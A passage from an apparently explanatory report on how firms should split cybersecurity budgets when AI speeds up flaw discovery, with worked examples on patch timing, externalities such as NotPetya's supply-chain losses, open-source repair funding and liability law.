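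Mozilla, whose engineers also control their own code, had a similar experience. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two releases before.

The 2,100 figure is Anthropic's count of its own product's success. The company didn't say how many proposed patches customers rejected or rewrote, how many later broke something, or how serious the flaws were. The figure shows that firms can fix their own code fast with AI's help, but not how much of the work the AI did or how good that work was.

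For the example firm, a tool that doubled fixing capacity to 120 flaws a month would save about $580,000 a year if staff chose flaws at random, and about $310,000 if they already ranked them. To double capacity, the tool would have to speed up every step of a fix. A firm that mostly buys its software receives patches already written, and its staff spend their time testing and installing them. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that a model that finds a flaw in seconds may not identify what else breaks when someone fixes it. Before buying a patch-writing tool, a firm should time a few recent fixes to see how many of the hours went into writing code.

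### Spending that works when a patch is late

The other budget lines protect a firm while flaws remain unfixed. Anthropic's May advice to network defenders included stricter default settings, multi-factor authentication and full logs, because these help whether or not a patch arrives in time. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC made a similar point to Axios about firms that can't get the newest models.

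The table divides the example firm's $675,000 among five purchases, starting with the one that saves the most per dollar and recalculating the savings after each. The effects are invented to fit the Gordon–Loeb result, so the table shows how to divide a budget but is not evidence of what the money would buy.

| Purchase | Yearly price | Assumed effect | Saving if bought alone | Saving in this order |
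|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups, with regular test restores | $100,000 | Loss from a breach falls from $20 million to $14 million | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |
| Outside monitoring day and night, and walls inside the network | $250,000 | Chance of failing to contain an intruder falls from 25% to 10% | $3.34 million | $2.34 million |
| Retiring or isolating old software, and limiting what AI tools can reach | $100,000 | One fewer opening a year | $1.24 million | $0.42 million |
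| Logins that need a hardware key | $125,000 | Half as many openings through passwords and deceived staff | $1.18 million | $0.41 million |
| Ranking flaws | $100,000 | Half as many openings through flaws | $1.18 million | $0.27 million |
| Total | $675,000 | | $8.74 million | $5.24 million |

The five savings in the "alone" column add up to $8.74 million, more than the $6 million the firm expected to lose before buying any of them, because each purchase removes some of the risk that the others would have removed. A security chief who presents five separate business cases will therefore overstate the total savings, even if each one is accurate. The finance chief should ask for the savings in sequence, with each purchase assessed on the risk left by the ones before it.

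After the fifth purchase, the remaining expected loss is about $764,000, close to the formula's $775,000. Spending another $100,000 on staff to fix vulnerabilities would save only about $23,000, so the firm should stop. If a real firm's estimated savings add up to much less than the formula predicts, its α was too high and it should recalculate its total budget.

The order depends on the kind of loss a breach would cause. Backups come first here because the example assumes that much of the $20 million is lost trading and ransom. They do nothing about stolen customer records. If most of the loss came from theft and lawsuits, and backups cut it by only $1 million, they would save $300,000 and rank last when each purchase is considered alone.

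Monitoring has the largest effect because it helps however the attacker got in. Its effect is also the easiest to overestimate. If the new service reduced the chance of failing to contain an intruder only to 20%, it would save $1.04 million by itself, less than a third of the figure in the table. The firm can estimate the actual reduction by paying testers to break in before and after it signs the contract.

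Removing old software deserves a larger share of the budget than the software's size suggests, because unsupported servers get no patches and extra fixing capacity won't help them. Removing them also shortens the monthly queue, a saving not included in the table.

Hardware keys stop an attacker who has stolen a password, but they would not have stopped a Binance engineer from running a malicious file on a work computer. Verizon found that flaws now start far more breaches than passwords do, but the share for passwords may be low partly because many firms have already bought better logins. A firm that has not may face more password attacks than the average.

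### What haste costs

Patching faster carries its own risk, because a patch can break the system it protects. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Qualys figures reported in The Straits Times. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

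A run of outages in November showed the danger. The clearest case is the US National Security Agency, which lost an internal network on 17 November. The agency called it routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patching after an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

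The evidence on the other outages is weaker. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had trouble in the same week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the bank outages, and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a report that the banks themselves had blamed such fixes. JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its own outage of 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix. It had begun installing that fix over the summer, so the patch was hardly rushed, and it didn't say whether the fix was related to security.

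A firm can decide whether to rush a patch by comparing the value of the fix with the expected loss from an outage. Suppose a failed patch costs the example firm $500,000 in lost trading, and a month of testing removes the benefit of patching because exploits now arrive within days. Before the firm buys anything else, fixing each of the 60 flaws at the top of a good ranking is worth about $2,400 on average, so it should rush those patches if fewer than about one in 200 causes an outage. Fixing each of the other 240 is worth about $425, so rushing those patches makes sense only if fewer than about one in 1,200 causes an outage.

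If one rushed patch in a thousand fails, rushing the 720 top-ranked patches in a year would cost $360,000 in outages and prevent $1.7 million of breach losses. Rushing the other 2,880 as well would cost another $1.4 million in outages and prevent $1.3 million of breach losses, so the firm would lose money on them even before paying staff to install them.

The firm can lower the patch failure rate without waiting a month. It can install a patch on a few machines first and keep a quick way to undo it. It can also block the attack at the firewall while it tests, or take the system off the internet. Staff who have practised restoring from backups will recover faster from a bad patch, so spending on recovery also reduces some of the harm from patching quickly.

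Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is annoying but better than a collapse. He told Forlini he hopes discovery and patching will peak and then slow as the underlying faults get fixed. The Glasswing backlog suggests the peak is some way off, at least for open-source software.

### Signs of a badly split budget

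Most of these need only a firm's own records:

- The number of confirmed, unfixed flaws rises every month, and the firm is about to buy another scanner.
- Staff fix severe flaws on internal machines while lesser ones on internet-facing systems wait.
- Nobody can produce a current list of the systems that strangers can reach, or of the software that no longer gets patches.
- The same few people check new reports, install patches and deal with alarms, so each new tool slows down the other two jobs.
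- Emergency patches cause more outages each quarter, or the firm has no record of how many they caused.
- The firm pays for backups, but nobody has restored a whole system from them in the past year.
- Testers who start from one employee's laptop reach the customer database, and the following year's new money goes to finding flaws.
- The savings promised in the separate business cases add up to more than the firm expected to lose.

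## Spending now or waiting

The $675,000 budget covers a single year, but some security purchases last much longer. A firm can cancel a monitoring contract next year, but it can't get its money back on a rebuilt network. If AI has permanently raised the breach probability, the example firm should buy protection that lasts. If the risk will fall once defenders have repaired the flaws that AI is finding now, the firm should rent extra protection until then.

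### The case for a passing surge

AI may make usable flaws scarce by helping defenders find and fix most of them. Until recently, searching for flaws took so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the code, and seldom the same part. Suppose attackers know of 20 serious flaws in a program, and defenders search independently. If defenders find and fix 5% of the program's flaws, attackers can still use about 19 of theirs. If defenders fix 90%, attackers are left with about 2. The old pattern was close to the first case. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held zero-days each year.

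AI makes the second case conceivable, because a developer can have a model read a whole program and then check new code before releasing it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla's engineers had not seen Mythos Preview find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They also don't expect new kinds of flaws that humans can't understand, because Firefox is built in modules that people can reason about.

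Firefox's figures can't confirm this yet. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to a chart on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to better ways of steering them and filtering their output. Because the count rises with the quality of the search, it doesn't show how many flaws remain. A fall in the count while Mozilla kept searching just as hard would be much better evidence.

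Even on the hopeful view, 2026 and 2027 would be dangerous. Attackers can study every patch for an old flaw, and a study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Researchers disagreed about this long before AI was used to find flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used 1,391 flaws from a US government database to check whether discoveries became rarer as software aged. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he pooled all the flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he estimated a half-life of about two and a half years. He couldn't rule out that there was no decline.

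In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter got a different answer from better data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first and kept a public record of every change, which let the researchers date each flaw. People reported 140 flaws in seven and a half years, and 87 of those were already in the version the study started from. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about 68% of all the old flaws had been found.

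In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

AI has exposed a weakness in these estimates. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied. Shi and colleagues' evidence indicated that Firefox was improving until 2020, but six years later it needed 423 fixes in a month. The studies could measure only how fast people were running out of flaws they knew how to find, and neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard anyone was looking.

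So the optimists are right only if current models are near the limit of what any search can find. That is uncertain, and theory doesn't settle it. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) quotes the researchers Spring and Illari, who argue from the theory of computation that undiscovered flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice". But an unlimited supply would be of little use to attackers if the remaining flaws took years of computing to find.

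New code complicates the picture further. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats undiscovered flaws as a pool that developers keep refilling:

change in the pool = flaws added − flaws found − flaws removed by rewriting or retiring code

The number of flaws found each month is proportional to the number in the pool and to the speed of the search. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month to a program and, at the old speed, people would find half of the flaws present at any time within two and a half years. Ignoring code rewrites, the pool settles at about 870 flaws, and people find 20 a month. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, discoveries jump to 200 a month. They fall to about 65 a month after six months and 31 after a year, and eventually return to 20, with about 87 flaws left in the pool.

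The surge in this example comes from clearing an old stock of flaws. Afterwards attackers have far fewer secret flaws to choose from, but firms still have 20 new patches a month to install, as they did before AI. If developers use AI to write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the monthly number settles at 40. If they use it to catch flaws before release, the number could fall well below 20.

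The age of newly found flaws would help show how far the stock of old flaws has been cleared. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported severe flaws at least a decade old several times more often in 2026 than before, as one would expect while that stock is being cleared. If most new reports in 2027 concern recent code, the clearing is probably well advanced.

### Why the risk may stay high

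Fewer flaws in new software would do little for devices that can't receive updates, such as old routers and factory controllers, or for the many firms that leave known flaws unpatched. For these firms, every discovery by a defender can make things worse. Rescorla worked out when publishing a flaw reduces the total harm:

chance that criminals would find it anyway × (harm from secret use + harm after publication) > harm after publication

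If secret use of a flaw adds a fifth to the harm, finding and publishing the flaw reduces expected harm only when the chance that criminals would find it themselves is above 83%. AI raises that chance, since criminals can run similar models on the same code, but it also raises the harm after publication, because attackers can now produce exploits within hours. Rescorla recommended moving effort from finding flaws to patching, and that advice is still good.

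Mozilla warns that heavy use of AI to write code could make programs too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

Flaws account for less than half of the example firm's openings. If attackers ran out of usable flaws, the firm would still have 2.3 openings a year through passwords, deceived staff and its own AI tools. With an 8.5% chance of a breach from each, v would be 18%. To get v back to 10%, the firm would also need AI to stop helping attackers deceive staff and move through networks, or would need its defenders to catch up in those areas.

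The 30% figure may be too high today, because Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack in public records. Some of the assumed speed-up may therefore predate 2026, and some may not have happened yet.

### What waiting is worth

A company that can't tell whether a purchase will pay for itself may do better to wait until it knows more. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats an example that Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn used in 2003 to show this. A company can hire security consultants for $1 million a year, with no refund. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and after one month the company will know which.

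Hiring at once saves an expected $1.44 million and costs $1 million, for an expected gain of $440,000. If the company waits a month, it hires only if the saving turns out to be $200,000 a month. Over the remaining eleven months that saves $2.2 million, or $1.2 million after the fee. The chance of this is 50%, so the expected gain from waiting is $600,000. The option to wait is worth the difference between the two expected gains, $160,000. It is worth more when the payoff is more uncertain or the purchase is harder to undo.

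Better information can replace waiting. If other firms' shared experience lets the company predict the saving with 85% accuracy, the company should hire at once if the signal is good and wait if it is bad. Its expected gain is then $646,000. Sharing is better than simply waiting whenever the accuracy is above 72%.

AI can reverse the advice to wait by raising the cost of a month's delay. If it triples both possible savings, to $120,000 and $600,000 a month, the contract pays for itself in either case, so nothing the company learns by waiting could change its decision, and the delay costs it $360,000. A rise of about 50% in both savings is enough to make hiring immediately the better choice.

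Many firms wait to invest in security until they learn from a breach of their own. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target said it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology. The four companies that Gordon and colleagues studied all raised their security spending immediately after being breached.

### Repairing the weak point that the last attack used

Waiting also has an advantage when attackers pick the easiest way in, because each attack shows the firm a weakness that attackers will use. Suppose a firm has ten weak points that each cost $100,000 to fix, and attackers think only the three easiest are worth the effort. The firm doesn't know which three. If an ordinary attack costs the firm $100,000, suffering three attacks and fixing the weak point after each one costs $600,000 in total, while fixing all ten in advance costs $1 million.

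When AI lowers attackers' costs, more weak points become worth attacking. With eight such weak points, the reactive firm pays $1.6 million. The reactive policy also assumes that every attack costs the firm little and shows it what to fix. In the original case, if even one attack in 150 became a $20 million breach, the expected loss would cancel the $400,000 saving.

A firm can learn the same thing from testers without suffering the loss. If they charge $20,000 to find each weak point that attackers would use, the firm pays $360,000 in total with three such points and $960,000 with eight, less than either alternative. AI has made such tests cheaper, so firms have less reason to learn from real attacks.

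### Rebuild the network or rent the protection

About $327,000 of the example firm's $675,000 a year is worthwhile only while the risk stays high.

Suppose the firm can get that extra protection from either yearly contracts or a network rebuild. The rebuild costs $1 million now and $100,000 a year to run, and it lasts five years. It can't replace any of the $347,000 that the firm should spend even at a v of 10%. The table ignores interest.

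| | v stays at 30% | v returns to 10% after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the contracts | $1.64 million over five years | $0.65 million over two years |
| Cost of the rebuild | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |
| Losses the rebuild prevents after the firm would have cancelled the contracts | None | $0.57 million |
| **Result of choosing the rebuild** | **$137,000 better** | **$278,000 worse** |

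In the right-hand column, the rebuild still protects the firm in years three to five, but with v at 10% that protection is worth only about $189,000 a year. The rebuild pays if the chance that v stays at 30% is above 67%, though that threshold is sensitive to the details.

| Change to the example | Chance of a lasting rise at which rebuilding now pays |
|---|---|
| The firm can rent for two years, then decide | 84% |
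| The rebuild takes a year to finish | 75% |
| None | 67% |
| Contracts cost 20% more | 24% |
| The rebuild lasts seven years | 14% |

The 84% reflects the value of waiting. If the rise lasts, the rebuild costs about $27,000 a year less than the contracts, so waiting two years loses only $55,000. If the rise passes, the firm avoids a $278,000 mistake. This assumes that the price of a rebuild stays the same and that two years are enough to tell whether the rise will last. Contract prices matter just as much, and may well rise if many firms compete for the same security staff.

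A return to exactly 10% is also the most favorable case for renting. If v falls only to 18%, the level it would reach if flaws ran out, the firm would keep about $150,000 a year of the contracts, and rebuilding would be slightly better. A board that expects v to fall no lower than 18% should rebuild now.

The result also changes if the rebuild can replace older purchases. Suppose that, once v fell, the firm could cancel $327,000 a year of the contracts it had before AI raised the risk. The rebuild would then be $137,000 better in both columns, so the firm wouldn't need a forecast. The example firm can therefore safely put money into lasting protection up to the level it would want at a v of 10%. It should rent the rest unless renting becomes expensive or the firm is confident that the risk will stay high.

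## Harm to others that the firm leaves out of its budget

The $675,000 a year counts only the losses that the example firm itself would bear, whether it rents its protection or builds it. A breach also hurts people who have no say in the budget. Customers lose their private data, other companies can't get goods they ordered, and attackers may use the firm's network to reach someone else's. Economists call these losses externalities, a term for any cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser does not count. A firm that ignores them spends too little from society's point of view. It can also spend too much, if its spending only sends the attacker to a neighbour.

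### Adding other people's losses to the model

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added externalities to the Gordon–Loeb model in 2015. If E is what a breach costs everyone else, the best spending for society is the amount that minimises

S(z, v) × (L + E) + z

With the proportional formula, that amount is

z = (√(αv(L + E)) − 1) / α

Suppose a breach of the example firm would cost others $20 million on top of the firm's own $20 million. Counting both losses, the best level of spending rises from $675,000 to $995,000. At that level, the firm would be about $94,000 a year worse off than at its own optimum, and everyone else would be about $227,000 a year better off.

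| Harm to others from one breach (E) | Best spending for society | Breach probability that remains | Yearly loss to society if the firm spends $675,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $675,000 | 3.9% | $0 |
| $5 million | $766,000 | 3.5% | $11,000 |
| $20 million | $995,000 | 2.7% | $133,000 |
| $80 million | $1,632,000 | 1.7% | $1,180,000 |

The shortfall grows with the breach probability. When v was 10%, the firm's own best budget was $185,000 below society's. At 30% the difference is $321,000, even though the firm has responded to the higher risk in its own best interest. The shortfall is also larger where security spending is unproductive. If halving the risk cost $6 million, the best choice for the firm would be to add nothing, while the best choice for society would be for it to add about $2.5 million.

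The estimate of E should leave out anything already in L. If customers sue and win, the firm pays for that harm, so it belongs in L, the firm's $20 million loss. Some of L may also not be a loss to society. If rivals gain $8 million from sales they pick up while the firm is offline, the combined loss is $32 million instead of $40 million, and the best spending for society is $880,000.

According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's 2026 paper on budgeting still lists harm to customers and supply chains among the obstacles to good decisions. Few firms have an estimate of E, and little research provides one they could use.

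### What NotPetya cost the customers

The best measurement comes from NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It spread through a program that firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting, then through the worldwide networks of multinationals with Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Together they lost about $1.8 billion, including reported costs of $670 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk.

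The researchers then compared 233 customers of those companies with similar firms in the same country and industry whose suppliers had not been hit. The customers' yearly operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the others, which is a quarter of the typical firm's profit. That adds up to about $7.3 billion, four times what the victims lost. The damage fell on customers with fewer than five suppliers in the victim's industry, and the rest had no measurable loss. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' customers.

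A ratio of four to one would put E at $80 million for the example firm and the best spending at $1.6 million, but that ratio is probably too high for most firms. NotPetya was the most damaging cyberattack in history when Crosignani and colleagues wrote, and it stopped factories and ports for weeks. Their comparison may also overstate the net loss. If a customer's sales went to an unaffected rival in the comparison group, the estimated damage includes both the customer's loss and the rival's gain.

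The breached suppliers also bore some of the harm, because affected customers became more likely to drop them and sign up others. A firm whose customers can easily replace it therefore has a smaller E and a stronger reason of its own to avoid a breach. The difficult case is a supplier that nobody can replace, because its breach does the most harm to others and drives away the fewest customers.

A firm can roughly estimate its own E by listing the customers who have few other sources for what it sells, working out what a three-week stoppage would cost each of them, and adding the harm to people whose data it holds.

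### When a neighbour's weakness becomes the firm's own

Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw that NotPetya used, but installing it did not fully protect a computer. The malware could infect one unpatched computer, collect the passwords stored there and use them to enter patched ones. A firm's protection therefore depended partly on whether everyone connected to it had installed the patch.

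*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows how ignoring harm to others can leave everyone unprotected. Its main example is airlines deciding whether to screen bags when a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. Suppose each of two firms has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 through its own weakness, and protection costing 95 removes that risk. An unprotected firm also has a 20% chance of passing the damage to the other, whether or not the other is protected. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

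| | The other firm is protected | The other firm is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| This firm buys protection | 95 | 295 |
| This firm does not | 100 | 280 |

Each firm does best by matching the other. If both buy protection, each pays 95 and neither gains by stopping. If neither buys it, each expects to lose 280, but a firm that bought it alone would raise its cost to 295. Protection is worth less to a firm that expects to be hit through its neighbour anyway.

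AI could worsen this trap by helping attackers move from one company to the next. If the chance of passing on the damage rises from 20% to 40%, the cost when both firms stay unprotected rises from 280 to 460, but one firm's benefit from protecting itself alone falls from 80 to 60.

A dangerous bag can destroy only one plane, but one infected computer can infect all the others in its network. If protection is worth 100 to an isolated firm, it is worth about 82 to a firm with nine unprotected neighbours in the airline case and about 13 in a computer network. As the computer network grows, the benefit shrinks towards zero.

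Kunreuther and Heal suggest getting enough members to invest that the rest follow. Suppose protection costs 50 in a network of ten such firms. A firm should buy it if at least six of the other nine are protected. If a large customer or a trade association required six firms to buy protection, the other four would buy it too, in their own interest. Requiring only five could leave the other five unprotected. An association could also refuse connections from firms that don't follow its rules, as airlines could refuse transferred bags from carriers that don't screen them.

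A firm can limit what a supplier's login reaches and monitor how it is used. Kunreuther and Heal leave this defence out of their model by assuming that a protected firm can do nothing about damage arriving from outside. The $250,000 that the example firm spends on monitoring and internal walls works against intruders who enter through a supplier as well as those who enter from the internet.

### Whose effort decides the outcome

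How far firms underspend depends on how their efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases. In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as with a wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, as with several walls of which the highest is enough.

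In the total-effort and best-shot cases, only the party with the most to gain per dollar of cost makes any effort. That effort is too low because the party ignores what the others gain. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain sets the level of effort for everyone, since nobody benefits from exceeding the lowest effort.

Finding a flaw in widely used software is close to a best shot, because one successful search is enough for the supplier to learn what to repair. Installing the patch is closer to a weakest link among connected firms, because attackers need only one unpatched firm. Varian's paper doesn't discuss AI, but its logic suggests that AI, by making flaws easier to find, pushes connected firms towards the weakest-link case.

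AI now lets attackers check every potential target. Suppose a manufacturer has 50 suppliers with access to its network, and one of them has left a serious flaw open. An attacker with enough skilled labour to examine five suppliers has a 10% chance of picking the right one. An attacker whose AI examines all 50 will find it. The manufacturer's risk therefore depends most on its least secure supplier, whereas the typical supplier's security used to matter a good deal.

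When the lowest budget on a network determines everyone's risk, some of a firm's best security spending is on other firms' systems. Suppose the example firm shares a network with a small supplier that would lose only $2 million in a breach, and the lower of their two budgets sets the breach probability for both, by the same formula as before. The supplier's own best budget is $145,000. If it spends only that, the example firm gains nothing by spending more, and both face a 12% breach probability. The best budget for the two together is $474,000 each, which lowers the probability to 5%. The example firm could pay the supplier's entire increase of $330,000 and still come out about $746,000 a year ahead.

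A firm can isolate its suppliers from its own systems, so they are not pure weakest links. But a firm is not using the cheaper remedy when it sends a security questionnaire to a small supplier that can't afford to fix the problems the answers reveal.

Some firms matter to others because of their position in a network. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, call a firm a gatekeeper if an infection has to pass through it to spread from one part of the network to another. A firm's incentive to spend depends on how well others shield it, but the best spending for society depends on how well it shields others. An IT provider that connects hundreds of small companies should therefore spend far more than its own losses would justify. In *Cyberattacks in supply chains*, a study of seven major incidents, Zhang, Ba and Li (2026) describe attackers using trust in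 such third parties to get around a company's outer defences.

### Spending that sends the attacker next door

The argument so far implies that firms spend too little, but this changes if attackers compare firms' defences when choosing victims. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar alarm with a sign outside. A burglar who would otherwise pick one of ten identical houses at random will skip the one with the sign, which shifts its risk to the others and raises each one's chance of being burgled from one in ten to one in nine.

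A hidden defence can also protect people who don't buy it. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so each device made stealing any car riskier, and buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Concealed monitoring and decoy servers may have a similar effect on computer crime, but a public security badge probably works more like the sign.

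Acemoglu and colleagues combine both effects in a model of two connected firms and an attacker who sees their defences before choosing which to attack. When one firm spends more on security, it is less likely to infect the other, but the attacker is more likely to choose the other. In one example, each firm buys a 66% chance of resisting an infection, when 63% would be best for the two together. Under the example's cost formula, the extra protection raises each firm's security bill by about 13%, but the net waste is only about 0.2% of what each has at stake.

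The waste can be larger when deterrence is all or nothing. If a determined attacker had chosen the example firm, the firm could spend another $79,000 to make the attack unprofitable and remove $1.9 million of expected loss. If the attacker then turned to an identical firm that had not spent the $79,000, the money would have prevented no breach. But if every such firm spent it, the attacker would have no profitable target left, and the spending would have been worthwhile. Diversion is therefore most wasteful when only some firms can afford to deter.

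Bono's contest formula assumes that attackers use AI to wear down defences. He extends it to argue that attackers go after the firm with the highest expected payoff, so each firm overspends on its own defences to avoid being that firm. Every firm also underspends on sharing threat information, since most of the benefit goes to others. Bono would have society move money from firms' own defences to information sharing. He describes this as an economic argument by extension and doesn't prove it in his model, which has only one defender.

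The second half of Bono's claim is stronger. Firms overspend only if attackers look at their defences before choosing targets. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if attackers choose by other characteristics, such as wealth, the results are much like those for random attacks, which always lead to underspending in their symmetric networks. AI also weakens diversion by making it cheaper to attack both a firm and its neighbour. The example firm faces mostly indiscriminate scanners, which reach its neighbours however much it spends, so the $995,000 is a better guide for it than any argument for spending less.

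### Warnings that mostly help other firms

A warning is valuable because attackers reuse their methods. Suppose a campaign gives attackers one opening at each of 20 firms like the example firm, and each opening has an 8.5% chance of becoming a $20 million breach. If the first firm attacked sends the others the attackers' addresses and malicious files, and the warning halves that chance at the other 19, it prevents about $16 million of expected loss. The firm that sends it gets none of that benefit, and has to spend staff time during a crisis and admit that it was attacked.

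Firms have more reason to report attacks if they belong to a group that sends warnings only to members who report. If each of the 20 firms is equally likely to be attacked first, each has a 95% chance of benefiting from another firm's warning, which is worth about $800,000 per campaign. These figures are invented, and the benefit would be much smaller if attackers could easily change their methods for each victim, which AI helps them do. Warnings about behaviour that is hard to change, such as how intruders collect passwords once inside, should then stay useful longer than lists of addresses.

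Bono also points out that shared warnings can't stop the initial compromise of a software supplier whose update then carries the attack to its customers. The warnings help only with detecting what the attackers do next. For these customers, paying for better security at the supplier may achieve more than faster warnings.

### Who pays to repair open-source software

Open-source software is a clear case of an externality in security, because anyone may use it and the people who repair it often earn nothing from it. Anthropic gives the example of wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for a wolfSSL flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers' patch protects every user who installs it, whether or not they paid anything.

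Each firm's share of the benefit from repairing a shared component can be too small to justify paying for the work. Suppose flaws in one component cost each of 100 firms $100,000 a year in expected loss, and $100,000 of repair work would halve the risk for all of them, with the usual diminishing returns after that. The first dollar a firm spends on repairs saves that firm no more than a dollar, so none of them pays. Together they should spend $900,000, or $9,000 each, which would cut each firm's total cost, including repairs, from $100,000 to $19,000.

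If one of the firms had $400,000 a year at stake, it would pay for $100,000 of repairs and the other 99 would pay nothing, as in Varian's total-effort case. Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic, which says much of its own infrastructure depends on the projects it scanned, gave away up to $100 million in use of Mythos Preview and later set up its $35 million fund for open-source security. It also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort and process reports of flaws.

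The average wait for a serious patch is two weeks. If that meant two weeks of full-time work by an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, each patch would cost about $7,700. Patching the 4,460 reported flaws that had no known patch in November would then cost about $34 million, nearly all of the $35 million fund. Repairing everything the models had flagged, assuming 94% of it is real, would cost about $275 million. These rough totals are probably both too high, because a two-week wait seldom means two weeks of work and many of the flaws are minor.

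Somebody who understands the code has to check each change, so money alone won't clear the backlog. Varian's analysis implies that the party with the most to gain tends to do the work, although society would do better if the party that could do it with the least effort did it. Large companies have the most to gain from safe open-source code, but the maintainers can usually repair it with the least effort. The companies should therefore pay maintainers for their time before hiring engineers to learn the same code from scratch.

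Searching for flaws also burdens people outside the firm. A company that scans an open-source project and sends the project's volunteers 50 reports has spent perhaps a few thousand dollars, but it has given them months of work that never appears in its budget. A firm that scans the open-source code it depends on can avoid adding to this burden by checking each finding before reporting it and including a tested patch. This also helps the firm, which no longer has to reapply its own private fix to every new version once the project accepts the patch.

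## How liability law changes what the firm should spend

Liability law can make the example firm pay for harm to others that it ignores when setting its own budget. Under the rule of negligence, which governs most US injury claims, the firm pays only if it was careless. The best-known test of carelessness comes from a 1947 ruling by Learned Hand, a US appeals judge, about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under the Hand test, a firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

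AI changes both sides of that comparison. Suppose the example firm wrote its own ordering software, and a breach would do $20 million of harm to others. A few years ago, specialists would have charged $150,000 to search the code and fix what they found. The work would have lowered the yearly breach probability by 0.2 percentage points and prevented $40,000 of expected harm, so skipping it was not careless. With AI, the same work costs $50,000. Because attackers are now searching too, it lowers the probability by 0.6 points and prevents $120,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is now careless. Neither change alone would have made it careless, because the new $50,000 price is more than the old $40,000 benefit, and the old $150,000 price is more than the new $120,000 benefit.

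Courts rarely have such clean numbers and often look at what similar firms do, but matching them is a weak defence. In 1932 Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied them. A firm that skips AI scanning because its competitors do takes a similar risk. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues warn in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that firms' current ways of handling flaws may no longer satisfy regulators, consumers and business partners. They are lawyers who advise firms on this subject, and their warning is a forecast, not a report of court rulings.

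### When searching creates evidence

A firm that searches for flaws also creates a record of those it has not fixed. After a year, the example firm's record lists 2,880 confirmed flaws. If attackers use one of them, the victims' lawyers will ask for the list, which would not exist if the firm had never searched.

This can make it cheaper for the firm not to search for flaws. For example, a firm might expect to pay half of the harm to others, so that a breach costs it $30 million in all. Another $50,000 search would lower its remaining breach probability from 3.2% to 2.9%, which would save the firm $90,000. But if a quarter of the remaining breaches then came through a flaw on the list, and a court made the firm pay the other half of the harm in those cases, the firm's expected costs would rise by about $73,000. The search would leave the firm about $33,000 a year worse off, although it would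 leave society $70,000 better off.

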